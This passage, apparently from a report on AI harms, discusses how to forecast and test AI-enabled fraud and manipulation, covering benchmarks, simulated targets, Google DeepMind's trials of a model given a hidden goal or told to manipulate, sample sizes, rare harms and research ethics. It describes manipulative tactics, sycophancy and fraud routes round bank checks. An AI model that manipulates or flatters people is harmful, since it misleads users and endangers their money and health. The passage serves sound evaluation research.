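A strong objection to forecasting harm from human weakness is that people can stay just as gullible while the institutions around them get better at catching mistakes. Defenders can also use AI, for example to check emails for less than a cent each. Fraudsters would then need AI that could get around the checks too. The New York group allegedly had people play the lawyers and answer awkward questions. A system that did all of this alone would have to plan, improvise and stay consistent, so better defences may raise the threshold for harm closer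 to general competence.

But fraudsters can choose the easiest route. If banks hold suspicious transfers, fraudsters can ask for cryptocurrency instead, which was already involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Delays also annoy honest customers, so banks have a reason to keep the limits loose. When a lonely person becomes attached to a chatbot, there is no intermediary like a bank to step in. Adaptation will probably limit fraud against companies the most and harm from attachment the least.

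### Signs a forecaster could track

Loss figures arrive late, and the FBI's AI label depends on what victims happened to notice. Other signs could give an earlier or clearer warning:

- The cost of an attempt, compared with the gain from a success. Once the ratio falls below a success rate that criminals already achieve, the number of attacks is likely to rise even if the AI is no more persuasive.
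- Staffing in scam operations. If gangs that now rely on forced labour stop replacing the workers who chat with victims, AI has probably become cheaper than they are.
- The typical loss per complaint. If complaints rise while the median loss falls, fraudsters may be reaching people who weren't worth a human caller's time.
- Payments that banks stop. If attempted fraud rises and completed fraud doesn't, defences are keeping up. Banks can count both without knowing whether AI was involved.
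- Time spent by the heaviest chatbot users, rather than by the average user.

A forecaster should also decide beforehand what would count against the claim. If agents passed 90% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index while losses from AI-enabled fraud stayed small and no serious harm from chatbots had come to light, AI would have reached near-general competence without first doing much damage through human weakness.

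## Designing tests that measure effects on people

Companies test most AI abilities with benchmarks, in which the model answers a fixed set of questions and software counts how many it gets right. This is a reasonable way to test chemistry or programming, where a correct answer is correct whoever reads it, but manipulation depends on the reader. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, for example, lost about half its effect on people who had read its instructions. A single benchmark score could not have located a harm threshold for those people or for anyone else.

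Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how far language models' exam results can differ from their results with people. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a health website.

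The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full description of a medical problem. The rate fell to between 66% and 73% when participants described the problem to them, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants then named a relevant condition in their own answers less than 35% of the time, and the control group did better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on corresponding medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

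The models were from 2024, and newer ones would do better on the exam. But a manipulative model also has to learn something useful from the person, who then has to act on what it says.

### Four kinds of test

| Design | Cost | Speed | Ethical limits | Evidence that it predicts real effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading of outputs | Experts' time, or very little if a model does the grading | Hours to days | Few, since no target sees the messages | Weak |
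| Simulated targets | Cents per conversation | Hours | Few | Fair for ranking messages, poor for the size of an effect |
| Controlled trials with people | A few pounds per participant, plus staff | Weeks | Consent, and no serious harm | Good for short-term effects on similar people |
| Monitoring after release | Staff and computing | Continuous, but late | Privacy, and users may already have come to harm | Covers real use, but rarely identifies the cause |

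Trials with people are cheaper than commonly thought. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under eight weeks.

### Grading what a model writes

A message that experts find manipulative may not manipulate anyone. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, warns that people can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their view. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a relatively weak relationship between how effective an argument seems and how effective it is.

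Using a model as the grader makes the work cheaper but does not solve this problem. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on posts from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment. They paired 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's mind with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Each model played the original poster and judged whether a reply would change its view. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers often express this as kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that a judge achieves:

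(0.589 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.18

Some of the errors may come from the forum data, since a poster may never have read the unsuccessful reply. The models' judgments also matched one another considerably more than they matched the posters', so a panel of AI graders would often make the same mistakes. The models also underweighted emotional appeals, which is a serious fault in a test for scams.

### Simulated people

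A second model can also play the target for a whole conversation. At the prices used earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, simulating both sides of a 14-minute chat would cost about 25 cents.

Simulated people, however, are often too easy to persuade. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had chatbots make the case for greener behaviour to about 1,100 real Americans, simulated versions of the same people, and 1,200 invented people. When the chatbot did not personalise its arguments, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale among the real people, 5.0 among their simulated versions and 10.1 among the invented people. The simulated people even changed their answers about how much single-use plastic they used, a habit that a short chat could not have changed.

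Simulations are better at predicting which messages will work best than how large their effects will be. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites research by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were consistently too large. If the exaggeration were constant, researchers could correct for it by dividing, but in Doudkin and colleagues' study effects were exaggerated by a factor of about 3.5 for one kind of simulated person and 7 for the other.

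A simulation can come close to each group's average answer and still get the effect of persuasion wrong, because the effect is the difference between the averages. Suppose a real control group averages 60 and a persuaded group 62, while a simulation gives 57 and 66. Both simulated averages are within 4 points of the real ones, but the simulated effect is 9 points instead of 2.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple statistical models did, but their errors in estimating a message's effect were twice as large. Showing the language models answers from similar real people made their individual predictions more realistic, but raised one model's error about the effect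 on people's actions from 8 to 44 points.

Actions were the hardest outcome to predict, and they matter most for harm. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but at least 0.39 in one model's simulations. Simulated people act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do, so a test that uses them may show a change in behaviour where real people would change only their opinions.

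Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, got a better result by giving six models the starting views of 391 real people. Five of the models then showed no overall bias in predicting what those people thought after reading three Reddit comments, but all six failed without the starting views. The participants' views had changed little overall, so a simulator that simply repeated the starting views might also have done well. The models' simulated views changed more often than people's views did, but by smaller amounts.

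Simulating particular individuals is harder still. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.20 between people's answers and those of models given detailed information about them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. More capable models may not fix these problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that better general ability did not necessarily make a simulator more faithful.

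Simulations are still useful for choosing which messages to test on people and for trying instructions that would be too dangerous to use on them.

### Google DeepMind's trials in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trials of harmful manipulation. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each experiment covered one country and one subject: public policy, investment or health supplements.

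Participants gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group read cards with arguments favouring one side. The other two talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was told not to lie in one group and explicitly told to use manipulative tactics in the other. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to give up or risk bonus money.

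The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
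| Investment: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: spent bonus on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For people who changed sides on investment, the ratio for the model told to manipulate is:

(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.4

Here 327 people changed sides and 175 did not, compared with 153 and 282 in the card group. The share who changed sides was 65%, less than double the card group's 35%, although the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high.

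Of the three choices involving money, only investing the bonus showed a statistically significant effect, and it may not have been a mistake. The researchers told participants that a $1 stake could double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, the average return would be:

($2.00 + $1.00 + $0.50) ÷ 3 ≈ $1.17

A sensible person might therefore invest. The task shows that talking with a model can affect a financial choice, but it is weak evidence that the model can persuade people to make a bad one.

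The differences between topics are also hard to interpret. The health cards, which presented invented reviews from other users, were more persuasive than the investment cards, so the model was compared with a stronger baseline on health. The experiments did not include human manipulators, so they measure the target's defences but do not show how the model compares with a skilled human attacker.

Results differed between countries too. Participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and US to commit money or sign up for something in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became more convinced of their original opinion. A company that tested only users in the UK and US would have missed these differences.

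### How often a model tries, and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues separate *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. They measured propensity in the policy experiments by having another model look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model that had only a hidden goal. A company that only counted tactics would have judged the second model much safer, even though the two were about equally successful at changing people's minds on policy.

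Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while blaming other groups and casting doubt on sources of information were associated with more. The researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics, so fear may not have backfired; the model may have used it on people who were already resisting.

The counts of tactics are uncertain because the AI grader was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. In simulated conversations, the model told to manipulate used tactics in 64.5% of replies, more than twice the rate with real people. Tests with simulated targets may therefore misrepresent how a model behaves, as well as how people respond to it.

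A company needs both measurements to estimate how many people a model will manipulate. Suppose one model tries to manipulate people in 1% of conversations and succeeds in half of those attempts. Another tries in 30% and succeeds in 1% of them. Per 1,000 conversations:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 5

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 3

The model that makes few attempts does more damage. But efficacy alone is not enough to measure harm either, because honest arguments also change minds. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure *persuasive* efficacy.

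### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large trials. Suppose attitudes on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

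The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 1 percentage point:

2 × 7.84 × (25 ÷ 1)² = 9,800

For 4 percentage points:

2 × 7.84 × (25 ÷ 4)² ≈ 613

Detecting an effect a quarter as large requires 16 times as many people. At £4 per person for a 20-minute session, paying both groups would cost about £4,900 to detect the 4-point effect and £78,400 to detect the 1-point effect.

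*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports similar numbers for a trial in six countries. With about 600 people per group, the trial could detect an effect of 0.162 standard deviations, or about 4 points on this scale. Within a single country, it had only about 100 people per group and could detect only effects of about 10 points or more.

Asking people's opinion beforehand makes a trial more efficient. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer cuts the required sample to:

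9,800 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 3,500

### Harms too rare for a trial

Averages can hide a severe effect on a few people. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them has a psychotic episode. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the trial leaves plausible:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

A rate of 0.3% among a billion users would be 3 million people. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The limit assumes that the billion users resemble the participants and use the chatbot in the same way. Lowering it to one in a million, or 1,000 people among a billion users, would take a trial with about 3 million participants and no cases.

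Some people would have become ill anyway, so researchers also need a control group. To detect a doubling of a rare harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 people in each group.

Monitoring after release can cover very large numbers of people, but it usually has no control group. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania had this problem. A company could get better evidence by releasing an update to a random half of its users first. With about 4.5 million people in each half, the company could detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.075%.

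Even then, the company would be counting signs of distress in conversations rather than cases of illness, so an update that encouraged people to talk about their feelings could raise the count even if it helped them. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has happened.

### Rules for a better trial

A trial should deliberately recruit enough vulnerable people to analyse them separately, because a general sample may include too few. Testing whether a model affects them more than other people needs many more participants. If half the sample is vulnerable, detecting a 4-point difference between its effects on the two groups takes about 2,450 people in each arm, four times as many as detecting a 4-point effect overall.

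Participants should also be as unsuspecting as they would be in ordinary life. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had taken a short course on how language models work had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. A trial that begins by explaining manipulation to participants would therefore understate how much manipulation affects most users.

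One conversation is too short to test the effects of chatbots that people become attached to. A useful trial would last for months and include people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day, since the four-week ChatGPT trial had almost none of them.

Tests of fraud should use a realistic number of attempts at a realistic cost. A test that sends one phishing email per person would miss everyone who would have clicked on a later one. Researchers should also report the cost per success and compare it with that of a skilled human attacker.

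Finally, a trial should include the safeguards people already have, such as spam filters, bank checks and the chance to ask a friend. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could discover that the charities were invented, but this also removed an obvious defence. Testing the same attack with and without safeguards would show both how vulnerable people are and how much harm still occurs when they are protected. If 20% of people agree to a payment and a bank delay stops three quarters of those payments, 5% of people lose money.

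### Deceiving people without harming them

People who know exactly what a trial is testing will be on their guard, and researchers can't take people's savings to find out whether a scam works. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented funds, supplements and charities. In the investment experiments, they told participants that the study was testing a new financial platform. At the end, the researchers explained the deception in a video and written instructions, and participants had to pass a quiz about it. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work.

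Experiments with small stakes keep people safe, but they differ greatly from situations that cause real harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, acknowledges that how people behave in these studies doesn't necessarily predict how they behave in the real world. For example, someone who risks a $1 bonus may be much more careful with a pension.

Researchers can narrow the gap by asking for consent well in advance. Volunteers could agree to receive a fake scam call at some point in the next six months, without knowing when it will come or what it will sound like. By the time the phone rings, many will have stopped expecting it. The caller could ask for a transfer to an account the researchers control, and the researchers could cancel the payment and explain the test at once. Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, the volunteers would have agreed to take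 part.

Deliberately giving a more manipulative chatbot to people at risk of delusions or dependence would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly give half of them a less flattering version. If that group did better, that would be evidence that the ordinary version had been harming them, and nobody would have faced more risk than before. The trial would still need clinicians who could step in and a rule for stopping early if one version was clearly worse.

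### Who should run the tests

AI companies have the easiest access to unreleased models and usage records. They also have a reason to choose mild scenarios, strong comparison groups and outcomes that make their product look good. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran a small user trial that measured whether people liked the model and found that they did.

Universities and government institutes have less reason to favour a product, but they usually can't study a model before its release without the company's permission. A sensible arrangement would give an independent group early access and let it choose the scenarios, recruit the participants and publish the results. The company would pay through a shared fund. The group should register its outcomes in advance and keep the exact scenarios secret until the trial ends, so developers can't train a model to pass them.

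Google DeepMind has published the materials needed to repeat its studies. Other researchers could use them to test several companies' models against the same comparison group, which would reveal more than having each company test its own.

Monitoring has to involve AI companies, because they have the conversation records. Outside auditors could check how a company counts harmful cases and whether it assigned users at random. Banks should also help monitor fraud, since they can see whether money left an account and the company that made the model usually can't.
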